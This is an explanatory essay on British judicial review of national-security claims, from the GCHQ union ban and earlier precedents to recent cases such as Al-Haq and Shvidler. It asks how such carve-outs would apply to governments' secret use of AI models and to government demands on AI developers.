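# National Security, Judicial Review and Secret Government Use of AI

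## What does a national-security carve-out take away from the courts?

A national-security carve-out is any rule that exempts national-security matters from a law or from court review, or that narrows the review. Courts in many countries apply such rules when a government says that the safety of the state required a decision. Older disputes concerned troops, spies and deportations. A government can now raise the same defence over the AI models that its intelligence agencies run in secret, or over what it demands of the companies that train them. How much power a carve-out takes from the courts depends on what judges could have done without it.

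### Review without a carve-out

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether it acted wisely. *The Judge Over Your Shoulder* (2022), the Government Legal Department's guide for British civil servants, describes how the Home Office published a policy of reviewing each immigration detainee's case weekly at first and then monthly. Officials did not follow the policy, and the Supreme Court held the detention unlawful. A claimant must have standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake or injury, though English judges often accept a campaign group that speaks for the people affected.

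Judges usually quash an unlawful decision, so that it counts as never having existed, and leave the official to reconsider the merits. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Haringey council in London for consulting residents about a cut in council-tax relief without telling them of the alternatives, but it left the council to decide whether to make the cut. An Act of 2015 also requires judges to refuse a remedy if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error, unless there is an exceptional public interest in granting one. Unlike American judges, British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. If Parliament writes a carve-out into a statute, they can only read it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights.

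Most of the British government's powers come from statutes. The royal prerogative consists of the powers it holds at common law without an Act of Parliament, such as defence and treaty-making. A prime minister who sends a warship abroad relies on it. For a long time judges would decide whether a prerogative power existed and how far it reached, but not whether ministers had used it properly. Lord Fraser described that older position in *In re the Council of Civil Service Unions and others* (1984), a dispute over trade unions at the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ. The House of Lords' decision in that case allowed courts to review much of the way ministers use prerogative powers.

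Whatever the source of the power, courts will not decide some questions because they hold that they are not fit or entitled to do so. These questions are called non-justiciable. One example is whether a prime minister ought to sack a minister. But in 2021 the High Court agreed to decide what the words about bullying in the code of conduct for ministers mean, because judges can interpret a text without making the political choice. Non-justiciability therefore applies to particular questions rather than whole areas of government, and much litigation depends on how the claimant phrases the question.

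Two grounds of review, irrationality and proportionality, bring judges close to the merits of a decision. For irrationality, the court asks whether any reasonable decision-maker could have reached the decision. Claimants rarely win on this ground, but in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that ministers had acted irrationally by leaving a flaw in the benefits system that made some workers' payments rise and fall sharply because payday had fallen on a weekend. Proportionality is a more searching test, and in English law it applies mainly where a human right is at stake. The court asks whether a measure serves a legitimate aim, is suited to it, goes no further than needed and strikes a fair balance. A blanket policy of examining prisoners' letters to their lawyers while the prisoners were out of the cell failed that test in 2001 because it intruded further than safety required.

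A court defers when it gives weight to the executive's judgment on a question that the court still decides. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court gave weight to the Foreign Office's prediction that Iran would retaliate if Britain admitted an Iranian dissident to speak at Westminster. The court then ruled for itself that the exclusion was a proportionate limit on free expression.

### Five rules that share a name

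Lawyers use the term "carve-out" for different things, and a recent British case involved four of them. In September 2024 the government suspended licences for exports to Israel of equipment that Israeli forces might use in Gaza, because it had concluded that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law. It made an exception for F-35 combat aircraft parts that go into a shared international programme. The Defence Secretary had advised that even a brief break in supply would have "a profound impact on international peace and security". Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, challenged the exception, which everyone involved called the F-35 carve-out.

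A national-security carve-out is most complete when judges hold its subject non-justiciable, meaning unsuitable for a court to decide. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the High Court would not decide whether the exception for F-35 exports broke the Geneva Conventions, the Arms Trade Treaty or the Genocide Convention. Parliament had not made the treaty obligations part of domestic law, and the judges held that international relations and national security belong to ministers who answer to Parliament. A claimant can still raise a related question about the government's powers under domestic law. Al-Haq argued that the Export Control Act 2002 could not authorise exports that risked facilitating war crimes, which are offences under British statutes. The judges considered this argument but rejected it because, in their view, the exception had not created the danger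 to life in Gaza and ending it would not remove the danger. GLAN's *Court of Appeal refuses challenge to F-35 exports*, a statement by a legal campaign group, points out that the judges never found the exception compatible with humanitarian law.

An ouster clause is a statutory provision that purports to stop courts from reviewing a decision. Al-Haq did not face one. The best-known British example protected the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services. Under the clause, the tribunal's decisions, including those about its own jurisdiction, were not to "be liable to be questioned in any court". The tribunal had ruled that ministers could issue warrants covering a whole class of property instead of a named item, and a campaign group asked the High Court to review that reading of the statute. In *R (on the application of Privacy International) v Investigatory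 Powers Tribunal* (2019), the UK Supreme Court held by four to three that the clause protected only legally valid decisions, so a claimant could still argue that the tribunal had got the law wrong. That seems a large exception to such broad wording, and the dissenters thought the words had only one reasonable meaning. The exception might not last. Lord Carnwath, who gave the leading judgment, suggested that more explicit wording that also covered "purported" decisions might have worked, though he doubted that judges should ever give effect to a clause that wholly excludes them.

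When judges merely defer to the government, a claimant can still formally make any argument. Al-Haq could argue that the reasoning behind the exception had a logical gap, and the High Court examined the point before accepting that the government had no realistic prospect of persuading all its partners to cut Israel off. The difficulty is how much weight courts give the government's view. In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions against Russia, the majority insisted that a court must decide for itself whether a measure is proportionate. But they allowed ministers a wide margin on national security and foreign relations, and upheld a worldwide freeze on the assets of a British citizen. Lord Leggatt dissented. He thought that the government had not shown any rational connection between the freeze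 and the war, and that judges abdicate their responsibility if they defer to ministers on whether a burden on one person's liberty is fair. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) likened his dissent to Lord Atkin's in *Liversidge v Anderson*, a wartime detention case that lawyers now remember chiefly for Atkin's lone protest against judicial submissiveness. The disagreement in *Shvidler* is partly about which questions call for expertise, since a foreign minister probably knows more than a judge about what might sway the Kremlin, but it is much less clear that the minister knows more about fairness.

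Under secrecy rules, courts face the same legal question but lose material they need to answer it. In *Al-Haq*, the High Court gave a short closed judgment alongside its public one. The case involved special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing the excluded party's interests in closed hearings. The US government can go further by using the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case. A claimant can still argue from public facts, or ask the court to rule on what the law means before it considers the operation itself. The intelligence tribunal had considered the dispute over warrants this way, as a preliminary issue, and the UK Supreme Court took this as proof that judges can settle a point of law without endangering any security interest.

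A security exemption from a law's scope works at an earlier stage, because an activity that a law does not cover cannot breach it. The British criteria for arms exports tell ministers to refuse a licence where there is a clear risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. But the minister who issued them in 2021 said they would not prevent specific measures announced to Parliament. The High Court held that the F-35 exception was one of those measures and that the government had never claimed to apply the criteria to it. In *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025), the Court of Appeal relied heavily on that finding when it refused to hear an appeal. The criteria are guidance, but legislators have also put security exemptions into statutes, including the European Union's AI Act.

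A claimant facing an exemption can argue that the facts fall outside it or that another body of law still applies. The GCHQ unions made the second argument. The Foreign Secretary had signed certificates on national-security grounds that took away the staff's right to go to an industrial tribunal. The unions dropped their challenge to the certificates and asked the ordinary courts to review the ban on union membership itself.

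### Who decides where the edge runs

A national-security carve-out removes judicial review of the decisions it covers, so its boundary is the only limit it places on the government, and only if someone other than the government decides where that boundary lies. Lord Fraser's speech in the House of Lords shows how easily this limit can disappear. He wrote that powers with defined limits are "normally" subject to judicial control, and by "normally" he meant unless national security required otherwise. If the minister alone judges what national security requires, the minister can exempt any decision from judicial control by saying that national security requires it.

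Judges can enforce the limits of a carve-out by defining its subject matter, so that some things fall outside it whatever the government says, or by requiring evidence that a particular decision falls inside it. The UK Supreme Court did both in *R (on the application of Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), a case unrelated to national security. The prime minister had advised the Queen to suspend Parliament for five weeks shortly before Britain was due to leave the European Union. The High Court had called the matter non-justiciable. All eleven Supreme Court judges disagreed. They held that courts can always decide whether a prerogative power exists and what its limits are, whether or not they can review how it is used, and that this power did not extend to stopping Parliament from doing its work without reasonable justification. They found no such justification and ruled against the government.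 The only evidence of its reasons was a memorandum from an adviser, which explained why a new session should open in October but not why the preparations, which normally take four to six days, needed five weeks.

It would be rash to expect the same in a security case. The court called the case before it a "one-off", and the government had given it almost nothing to consider. A ministry that cites security can usually produce a letter from a senior official or minister describing grave consequences, and judges may not ask for much more. The majority in *Shvidler* required only that a sanction plausibly contribute to putting pressure on Russia. An evidential threshold, which requires the government to show by evidence that security was in fact the ground of its decision, can therefore be easy to meet.

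There are serious reasons for courts to review national-security decisions lightly. Judges see one dispute at a time, know little about military or diplomatic consequences, and cannot lose office for getting them wrong. The High Court said Al-Haq faced a "high hurdle" because two ministers accountable to Parliament had thought the exception vital to the country's security. That argument had some force in that case, since the government announced the exception to Parliament on the day it was made. It has much less force when Parliament never hears about a decision, which may well be true of secret uses of AI.

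Definitions are harder to apply to AI than to equipment that is clearly military, such as an ejection seat for a fighter aircraft. One office can use a general-purpose language model to draft letters about parking fines while another uses it to summarise intercepted messages, so a judge cannot tell from the system alone whether its use falls under national security. The judge has to ask what the government is using it for, which again requires evidence.

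### Four things a government can do with AI

When an agency uses an AI system itself, for example to sort through intercepted messages, it gives no orders to anybody, and the people in the messages do not know. People who do not know about a decision cannot show a stake in it. English judges also apply a stricter standing rule than usual to human rights claims, which only a victim of the breach can bring. Many such cases are therefore likely to fail for lack of standing before anyone raises national security.

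A government may also compel a developer, for instance by ordering it to hand over a model or change how the model behaves. The company knows about such an order and plainly has standing to challenge it. It can also dispute the government's legal power to make the order. Judges held in 1611 that the king has no prerogative except what the law allows him, and the UK Supreme Court repeated this in 2019. If ministers rely on a statute, the company can argue that the statute does not authorise the order, and judges are least willing to give up deciding that kind of question.

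Excluding a developer from government work seems milder, because a ministry, like any customer, has to be free to choose its suppliers. But the Government Legal Department warns that public law may govern that choice, even where private law governs the contract that follows. In 2014 the High Court quashed Blackpool council's refusal to consider a new tenancy for a firm of solicitors that had brought injury claims against it. The council had a statutory power to dispose of its property as it wished, but it had used the power to punish the firm. A developer can similarly argue that security is a pretext if a government shuts it out on security grounds, whether informally or through an American supply-chain-risk designation, a finding that a supplier's products endanger government systems. Mixed motives make this harder to prove. English judges generally look for the dominant purpose, or ask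 whether the improper one significantly influenced the decision.

Finally, a government may issue a gag order, for example to forbid a company to tell its customers about a demand. Such an order restricts speech directly, so judges who apply proportionality can ask whether a shorter or narrower ban would have protected the secret. The order also affects people who are not parties to it. The company may have standing and good arguments, but if it has altered a model under orders, the model's users do not know there is anything to challenge.

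## What did the GCHQ case decide?

The leading British case on national-security claims grew out of strikes over civil service pay. GCHQ protects the government's communications and intercepts foreign ones. From 1947 its managers encouraged staff to join trade unions and always consulted the unions before making important changes to conditions of service. But between February 1979 and April 1981, staff took industrial action seven times, mostly in support of national disputes rather than over complaints about GCHQ itself. On the worst day, 9 March 1981, about a quarter of them went on strike. Sir Robert Armstrong, the Cabinet Secretary, later swore that parts of the operation had virtually shut down. The unions disputed how much harm they had done, but they had boasted in their own literature that walk-outs had "severely hit secret monitoring stations". The House of Lords quoted that literature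 at length. A former director of GCHQ told MPs that when one of his subordinates tried to explain the dangers to a union's general secretary, the general secretary thanked him for pointing out where the union was "hurting Mrs. Thatcher the most".

Ministers at first held back from banning unions at GCHQ because a ban would have meant admitting what GCHQ did. They acknowledged its intelligence role in May 1983, after the conviction of a spy who had worked there. On 22 December 1983 Margaret Thatcher, acting as Minister for the Civil Service, gave an oral instruction that GCHQ staff could no longer belong to any union except a staff association approved by the director. The Civil Service Order in Council 1982, made under the royal prerogative, gave her the power to issue instructions about civil servants' conditions of service.

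The unions learned of the ban only when the Foreign Secretary announced it in the House of Commons on 25 January 1984. On 9 January, Armstrong had written to them promising consultations before any permanent introduction of lie-detector tests. According to *Council of Civil Service Unions et al v. The United Kingdom* (1987), the European Commission of Human Rights decision that later ended the unions' case in Strasbourg, staff who stayed received £1,000 for the rights they had lost. Those who refused could ask for a transfer or, failing that, take redundancy.

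### An argument that arrived late

The unions argued that fairness required the minister to consult them before imposing the ban. They did not ask the courts to decide whether the ban was a good idea. In the High Court on 16 July 1984, Mr Justice Glidewell agreed that the staff had a legitimate expectation of consultation, meaning an expectation that courts will protect because officials have made a promise or followed a regular practice. He declared the instruction invalid on that ground. The next day, Thatcher told the Commons that the government had won on the unions' other four grounds, according to Hansard (1984), the official record of parliamentary debates.

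The government first argued in the Court of Appeal that consulting the unions would itself have endangered security, and it did so in terms that Lord Diplock later called unjustifiably wide. Lord Lane, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted the argument in those terms on 6 August. He held that ministers were the sole judges of what national security required and that the courts therefore could not review the instruction.

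In the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, the government's barrister developed a narrower argument with some encouragement from the judges. He argued that ministers had not consulted because consultation might have provoked the disruption they wanted to prevent. Louis Blom-Cooper, for the unions, called this an "afterthought" and asked the judges to find that it had not been the true reason.

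The five judges unanimously dismissed the unions' appeal on 22 November 1984. All of them accepted that the unions would have been entitled to consultation if national security had not been at issue.

### Reviewing the prerogative

The judges first had to decide whether they could review the instruction, since Thatcher had acted under the prerogative. Her barrister, Robert Alexander, argued that courts could not review the Crown's own use of prerogative powers, or a minister's use of prerogative powers that the Crown had delegated to her. Lord Fraser assumed, without deciding, that Alexander was right about the Crown, but rejected his argument about ministers. If Parliament had given the minister the same power in the same words, she would have had to use it fairly, and Fraser saw no sensible reason why the words should mean something different in an Order in Council.

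Lord Brightman also confined himself to delegated powers. Lords Scarman, Diplock and Roskill were ready to review direct uses of the prerogative as well, though they didn't need to go that far because Thatcher's power was delegated. Lord Scarman thought that whether a court could review a power depended on "not its source but its subject matter". Lord Roskill thought that calling a minister's decision an act of the sovereign "savours of the archaism of past centuries".

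Some subjects remained outside judicial review. Lord Roskill tentatively listed treaties, defence, pardons, honours, the choice of ministers and the timing of Parliament's dissolution, and left room for others. He wrote that courts are not the place to decide whether the government should conclude a treaty or station its forces in a particular way. His only test for adding to the list was whether a subject suits the judicial process.

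Whether a court can hear a case therefore depends heavily on how the judge describes its subject. Lord Roskill treated the instruction as one about conditions of employment, which put it outside the excluded categories even though the employees worked for an intelligence agency. Lord Diplock wrote that the defence of the realm lay "at the heart of the present case". If the judges had used that description to decide whether they could hear the case, the unions would have lost before the court looked at the evidence. Instead, all five treated security as a possible excuse for breaking a duty that the minister otherwise owed.

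Lord Diplock also sorted the grounds of review under three headings that English lawyers still use. Illegality means that the decision-maker misunderstood or failed to apply the law that governs the power. Irrationality is very hard to establish, because the decision must be outrageous "in its defiance of logic or of accepted moral standards". Procedural impropriety covers unfair treatment of the people affected and breaches of procedures set by legislation. He thought that judges might one day add proportionality, which other European countries already recognised.

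These grounds do not all apply equally to the prerogative. Lord Diplock was clear that courts can review a prerogative decision for illegality even when it concerns national security. He found it hard to imagine a prerogative decision that a court could overturn as irrational, because such decisions usually involve weighing competing policies, which he thought judges did badly. The unions relied only on procedural impropriety.

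### Where the demand for evidence came from

Lord Fraser held that the government decides whether security outweighs the duty to act fairly, because only the government has the necessary information and courts are poorly suited to deciding such questions. But once a claimant has shown that the process was otherwise unfair, the government must "produce evidence that the decision was in fact based on grounds of national security". The modern evidential threshold comes from this requirement. Lord Fraser took both parts of his rule from a wartime Privy Council case about copper, *The Zamora* (1916).

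The *Zamora* was a Swedish steamship carrying about 400 tons of copper from New York to Stockholm. In April 1915 a British cruiser stopped it between the Faroes and Shetland, and the government claimed the cargo, arguing that it was meant for Germany. The Prize Court, which decides whether a country at war may keep what its navy has captured, took custody of the ship and the copper. Before the court had ruled on the claim, the War Department asked for the copper, and the judge released it.

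On appeal, Lord Parker rejected the government's argument that an Order in Council obliged the judge to hand the goods over. The Crown was a party to the case, and a court cannot act judicially if it takes orders from one of the parties. He accepted that a country at war may requisition a cargo in the court's custody, but only if it urgently needs the goods for defence or some other matter of national security and there is a real dispute about the cargo to try. The court must decide for itself whether the right to requisition applies.

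Lord Parker said judges should usually accept a responsible officer's sworn statement about urgency as conclusive. Those responsible for national security, he wrote, "must be the sole judges of what the national security requires". Lord Lane echoed those words in 1984. Yet the government lost in 1916, because the Director of Army Contracts had sworn only that the Crown desired to requisition the copper, not that the country urgently needed it. The government had also not answered an affidavit suggesting that the court ought to release the cargo at once. By then the War Department had taken the copper and perhaps used it, so the Privy Council could only give the owners permission to seek damages if they won the main case.

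Lord Scarman called this one of the more courageous decisions in British legal history, and it must have been hard to rule against the War Department in the middle of the First World War. But the decision placed only a modest limit on government. The official could have met the requirement of urgency by swearing to one more fact, and Lord Parker noted that the court would normally have let the government apply again with proper evidence.

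Lord Fraser also changed what the government had to prove. Lord Parker had wanted evidence that the country urgently needed the copper, whereas Lord Fraser wanted evidence that security was in fact the minister's reason for her decision. A claim about reasons is harder for an outsider to contest, because a government controls nearly all the evidence of its own reasons.

The judges' other main precedent was *Chandler and Others v. Director of Public Prosecutions* (1962), a criminal case in the House of Lords. Six anti-nuclear campaigners appealed against their convictions under the Official Secrets Act 1911. They had planned to occupy an airfield at Wethersfield in Essex and ground American aircraft for about six hours. The prosecution had to prove that they had a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the State". An air commodore testified that interference during an emergency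 would gravely reduce the squadrons' effectiveness. The trial judge refused to let the defence question him about nuclear weapons or call evidence that Britain would be better off without them.

The appeal failed. Lord Reid did not accept that a minister must always, or even generally, have the last word on the public interest, but he held that the Crown alone decides how to deploy and arm its forces. Whether nuclear bombs were good for the country was a political question, on which any juror might think his own opinion as good as anyone else's. Whatever the jurors thought of the bombs, they therefore had to convict if they found that the campaigners had meant to immobilise the aircraft in a way that could substantially impair their effectiveness.

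Lord Devlin reached the same result but was more sceptical of official opinion. In a passage reproduced in the case digest *Chandler (TN) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, he denied any general rule that, on national security, "it is what the Crown thinks to be necessary or expedient that counts". He accepted that a minister's statement of opinion is conclusive in the absence of bad faith or abuse, but only as proof that the minister holds that opinion. The judges in the GCHQ case disagreed about this speech. Lord Scarman thought it sound law, Lord Roskill thought it out of line with the other speeches in *Chandler*, and Lord Diplock wrote that he had read it repeatedly and "gained no help from it".

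### Five speeches and several tests

That disagreement reflects a larger one. Lord Scarman insisted that a court "does not abdicate its judicial function" when the government mentions security. On his approach, the government must first prove the facts that make security relevant. The court then accepts the government's opinion about what security requires, unless no reasonable minister could have held it. He applied every part of this test and was satisfied that Thatcher had feared disruption, that a reasonable minister could have feared it, and that a reasonable minister could have thought it a threat to the nation. Lord Brightman, in a short speech, likewise found that she believed in the danger "and reasonably believed" in it.

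Lord Fraser mainly asked whether security had been the actual reason for the decision. He added that the decision could reasonably have rested on security, but Blom-Cooper had conceded that point, so it is hard to tell how Lord Fraser would have ruled if the minister had been sincere but unreasonable.

Lord Roskill also demanded "evidence and not mere assertion", while holding that national security was one of the matters unsuited to the judicial process. He nonetheless found that more industrial action like that between 1979 and 1981 would have seriously compromised security, and that consultation would have further exposed GCHQ's weakness.

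Lord Diplock used the most absolute language. He wrote that what action security requires is "par excellence a non-justiciable question" and that the judicial process is "totally inept" to deal with it. But even he relied on what he called ample evidence that the risk of disruption was real, and he did not explain what he would have done without it.

Lord Diplock described the question of what national security requires as non-justiciable, but the judges did decide whether security had been the minister's reason. The common summary of the case, which uses his phrase to say that national security itself is non-justiciable, is therefore misleading. It also omits differences between the judges that could change the result of another case. A minister who offered no evidence would lose before Lords Fraser, Scarman and Roskill. A minister who proved that she sincerely held an absurd belief would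 still lose before Lord Scarman, and probably before Lord Brightman, but Lord Diplock's speech would give a claimant little support.

### Why the affidavit was enough

The crucial question was whether ministers had decided against consultation because they feared provoking a strike. The government's evidence on this came from Armstrong and was rather thin. In paragraph 16 of his affidavit he wrote that consultation would have served "to bring out the vulnerability of areas of operations" to people who had shown themselves ready to organise disruption. He did not write that fear of a strike was the ministers' reason, and Lord Fraser acknowledged that the affidavit did not directly support the government's argument.

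Ministers may have had reasons other than security for not consulting. They thought the decision important enough to announce first in Parliament. The government also later told the European Commission of Human Rights that ministers had not believed they had any legal obligation to consult, so they may simply not have bothered.

The House of Lords filled the gap by reading the affidavit as a whole, together with the unions' circulars. Armstrong had described in some detail how the unions had targeted GCHQ and refused to spare it. From this the judges inferred that ministers expected trouble if they gave warning. Blom-Cooper had conceded that a reasonable minister could have taken this view, so the judges had only to decide whether Thatcher actually had. Blom-Cooper pointed out that the government had been willing to consult about lie detectors, but Lord Roskill replied that the two matters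 were not comparable.

The inference seems fair, though not compelling. The evidence clearly shows that ministers had grounds for the fear, but less clearly that the fear was why they kept quiet.

### What would have defeated the claim in 1984?

The government had already lost before Glidewell J, when it did not argue that consultation was dangerous. It would probably have lost again if the only reason Armstrong gave for not consulting had been the wish to tell Parliament first, which is not a security reason. A well-advised ministry can easily avoid both mistakes.

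Proof of a different motive would have been harder for the government to answer, and there were some hints of one. The civil service union PCS records in its timeline of the campaign that Thatcher told union leaders of an "inherent conflict" between the structure of trade unions and loyalty to the state. That sounds like an objection to union membership itself, not just to strikes. *UK*, an article on the end of the ban by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, says she imposed the ban after the US National Security Agency expressed concern about industrial action.

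Neither point would likely have won the case. The unions had to show why ministers did not consult them, but these accounts concern why ministers wanted the ban. Besides, an American complaint about strikes at a listening station is a complaint about security. A minute showing that ministers had kept quiet to avoid a political row might have been enough, but the judges mentioned no such document.

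The unions could also have argued that the fear was unreasonable, as Lord Scarman's test allowed. They had more evidence for this than Blom-Cooper's concession suggests, and they later presented it to the European Commission of Human Rights. The last industrial action had ended in April 1981, more than two and a half years before the instruction. That same month, the Defence Secretary had told Parliament that industrial action had not affected operational capability in any area. The unions calculated that the 10,000 or so working days lost amounted to 0.1 per cent of working time. An all-party committee of MPs had also concluded that the government's explanation did not justify its delay. The government replied that it could not have acted before it acknowledged what GCHQ did, and that it alone could judge the effects of the strikes. The unions' own boasts were also in evidence, so they would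 probably have failed to show that no reasonable minister could have feared another strike.

A statute might have protected GCHQ staff better, because courts can review a decision for illegality even when security is at stake. Two employment Acts, of 1975 and 1978, normally protected civil servants' right to belong to a union. The Foreign Secretary could remove that protection from GCHQ staff only because both Acts allowed for certificates on national-security grounds. Without those provisions, ministers could hardly have used evidence about strikes to remove rights that Parliament had given.

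Even if the unions had won, they might have gained little, because ministers could have consulted them and then imposed the same ban. Lord Fraser was inclined to think that consultation would have been futile, especially as two of the unions had said they firmly opposed any no-strike agreement.

### Strasbourg and the end of the ban

The unions next relied on Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to join a trade union. This allowed them to argue that a complete ban was disproportionate to the danger, an argument they could not make in the English courts at the time. They had offered a binding agreement to keep GCHQ running, and they asked why the government needed to forbid membership when it was worried about strikes.

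On 20 January 1987 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they could reach the court in Strasbourg, declared the application inadmissible. Article 11 normally permits only restrictions that are "necessary in a democratic society", but a further sentence allows "lawful restrictions" on members of the armed forces, the police and the administration of the state. The Commission counted GCHQ's staff as members of the administration of the state, because their work protecting national security resembled that of soldiers and police officers. It therefore did not have to decide whether the ban was necessary. It found that the ban had a basis in national law and, "although drastic, was in no way arbitrary".

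In reaching that view, the Commission noted in particular that the House of Lords had unanimously accepted the government's security grounds. This read too much into the British judgment. The Law Lords had examined why ministers did not consult, and Lord Fraser had expressly declined to consider whether the instruction was justifiable on its merits. Neither the three British courts nor the Commission therefore decided whether security required a ban on union membership. A committee of the International Labour Organization had concluded in June 1984 that the government's action did not conform to the organisation's convention on freedom of association, but the government kept the ban.

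The union ban ended after Labour won the election of May 1997. On 15 May the new Foreign Secretary, Robin Cook, announced that GCHQ staff could again join the union of their choice. By then GCHQ had dismissed 14 people for refusing to give up union activity, and their reinstatement had become a celebrated cause in the trade union movement, according to Eurofound's *Disappointment at GCHQ?* (1997). Cook told MPs in June that managers were discussing compensation with the 14, and that management and unions would shortly negotiate a collective agreement with safeguards against disruption (Hansard, 1997). The unions had offered Thatcher's government a draft agreement for that purpose in 1984.

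## How have British courts tested security claims since 1984?

In the GCHQ case the Law Lords asked whether security had really been the minister's reason, and left most other questions to her. Parliament later gave judges a larger role. In 1997 it created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that hears appeals against deportation and similar decisions made on security grounds, and can consider secret evidence. A year later it passed the Human Rights Act, which makes it unlawful for ministers to breach the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Once the Act came into force in 2000, a judge hearing a human rights claim had to decide whether a security measure was proportionate, which the GCHQ unions could not have asked an English court to do.

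### Predicting danger

Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani national, got permission in 1993 to work in Oldham as a minister of religion. In December 1998 the Home Secretary refused to let him settle and decided to deport him. According to the Law Gazette's *Immigration law*, the government had information that he was involved with Markaz Dawa Al Irshad, which it regarded as an Islamic terrorist organisation. The Special Immigration Appeals Commission allowed Rehman's appeal because the government had not shown to a high degree of probability that he was a danger to national security.

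In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001), the House of Lords rejected that standard. Lord Slynn reasoned that a minister may deport someone as a precaution if the material shows a real possibility of harm. He still thought it fair to make the government prove any specific past act it relied on. Lord Hoffmann disagreed with even that requirement. He wrote that the minister's reasons were not "counts in an indictment" and that the question was whether the whole case against Rehman entitled the minister to conclude that there was a danger.

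The judges also held that supporting terrorism abroad could endanger Britain even if the violence was not aimed at Britain. Lord Hoffmann treated this as a matter of policy. Judges can say what the words "national security" mean, but ministers decide what serves it. In his view, the commission could still find that the minister's opinion had no factual basis or that no reasonable minister could have held it, and it could decide for itself whether a deportee would face torture.

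Lord Hoffmann wrote most of his speech before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a postscript he added that decisions with such serious consequences need a legitimacy that only people answerable to voters can give them.

### Detention without trial

After those attacks, Parliament let the Home Secretary detain, without charge or time limit, foreign nationals he suspected of terrorism but could not deport. This required Britain to suspend the Convention right to liberty. The Convention allows such a suspension only in a war or other public emergency threatening the life of the nation, and only as far as the emergency strictly requires. The detainees took their case to the House of Lords in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004).

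Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham gave great weight to the government's view because it was a political judgment and a prediction of what other people might do. Lord Hoffmann disagreed with the majority, even though he had written the postscript in *Rehman*. He believed the evidence of terrorist plots, despite the scepticism about intelligence that followed the Iraq war, but he did not think such plots threatened the life of the nation. In effect, he accepted the government's facts but decided for himself what the legal test meant.

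The government lost by eight to one. Seven of the judges ruled against it because the detention power was disproportionate and discriminated against foreigners. Some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, yet ministers dealt with them without detaining them. A foreign detainee could also go free by leaving the country, and one had gone to France. If these men were as dangerous as the government claimed, it made little sense to let them continue their activities abroad. The judges could see this flaw without reading any secret intelligence, and the Attorney General did not ask them to read it.

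The judges quashed the order suspending the right to liberty and declared the detention power incompatible with the Convention, but the declaration did not itself free anyone. Parliament replaced the power in March 2005 with control orders, which restricted suspects' movements and applied to British citizens too.

### A threat from an ally

In *R (Corner House Research) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2008), two campaign groups challenged the Director's decision to end an investigation into whether BAE Systems, a British arms company, had paid bribes to win contracts in Saudi Arabia. They had no human right to rely on. The Director had ended the investigation in December 2006, after Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism if it continued.

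The Director's evidence of danger came from other people. Ministers had passed on their assessments, and the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia had told him that lives in Britain were at risk. The Director had at first wanted to continue the investigation. The High Court held that he had given in to a threat without doing enough to resist it, but the House of Lords unanimously reversed the ruling. The Law Lords asked only whether he had stayed within the broad discretion that Parliament had given him. They thought he could rely on people who knew more about terrorism than he did, provided that he made the decision himself. Lady Hale said she would have liked to reach the opposite result.

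The Saudis had also threatened not to buy British fighter aircraft. An international convention against bribery forbids prosecutors from considering such commercial interests, and the judges accepted the Director's statement that he had not considered them. The security reason was probably genuine, but the case shows how difficult it is for an outsider to prove that another reason mattered when both support the same decision.

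### What courts still refuse to decide

In *Shergill v Khaira* (2014), a dispute about who controlled several Sikh temples, the UK Supreme Court gave its fullest account of non-justiciability. The Court of Appeal had stopped the case because it raised questions of religious succession, but the Supreme Court allowed it to continue because people's rights under a trust depended on the answers.

The judges said that a few questions, such as some about proceedings in Parliament, lie wholly outside the courts' constitutional role. A court may not answer these even when a person's private rights depend on them. The judges added that such cases should be rare because they can deny people justice. More often, a court declines to answer a question because no right in domestic law depends on it. For example, judges will not normally rule on whether Britain has broken a treaty, but they may if they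 need the answer to decide a claim under domestic law.

Al-Haq's challenge to the export of F-35 parts faced this difficulty and a strong security argument. Ministers argued that leaving the F-35 programme would undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO, according to the International Bar Association's *UK court rules supply of fighter jet parts to Israel is lawful*. In June 2025 the High Court accepted that the Business Secretary faced a "blunt choice" between making an exception for the parts and leaving the programme, according to the Gulf Daily News' *Court rejects NGO’s challenge over F-35 parts to Israel*. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November in *The King on the application of Al-Haq* (2025). GLAN, which supported the challenge, says that Al-Haq cannot take it any further in the courts.

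Lawyers also distinguish between the extent of a royal prerogative power, which is what it allows a minister to do, and its exercise, which is how the minister uses it within those limits. Extent is a question of law, so if a minister acts outside a power, a good security reason cannot widen it.

In *Miller* (2019), the UK Supreme Court treated its limit on suspending Parliament without reasonable justification as a question about the extent of the power, not how it was used. Critics replied that judges cannot apply this limit without examining the prime minister's reasons, which looks very much like reviewing how the power was used. They have a point, since the distinction is much less clear when judges derive a limit from constitutional principle than when a statute sets it. This gives claimants a strong incentive to argue that a minister lacked the power to act rather than that the minister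 used it badly.

### Citizenship and proof

Shamima Begum left London for Syria in 2015, aged 15, and lived under Islamic State. The Home Secretary took away her British citizenship in 2019 because the Security Service, MI5, thought she would be a danger if she returned. The Court of Appeal ruled that she had to be allowed back into Britain to take part effectively in her appeal. It thought the authorities could manage any danger by arresting or supervising her.

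In *Begum* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. The lower court had no evidence that supervision would work, and it had substituted its own assessment of the risk for the minister's. The Supreme Court told the immigration commission to ask whether the minister had acted unreasonably, ignored something relevant or made an error of law, and to decide any human rights issue for itself. In 2023, the commission found a credible suspicion that Begum had been trafficked for sexual exploitation, but it dismissed her appeal because it was for the minister to decide how much weight to give that suspicion. The Court of Appeal upheld the result in 2024, and the Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal.

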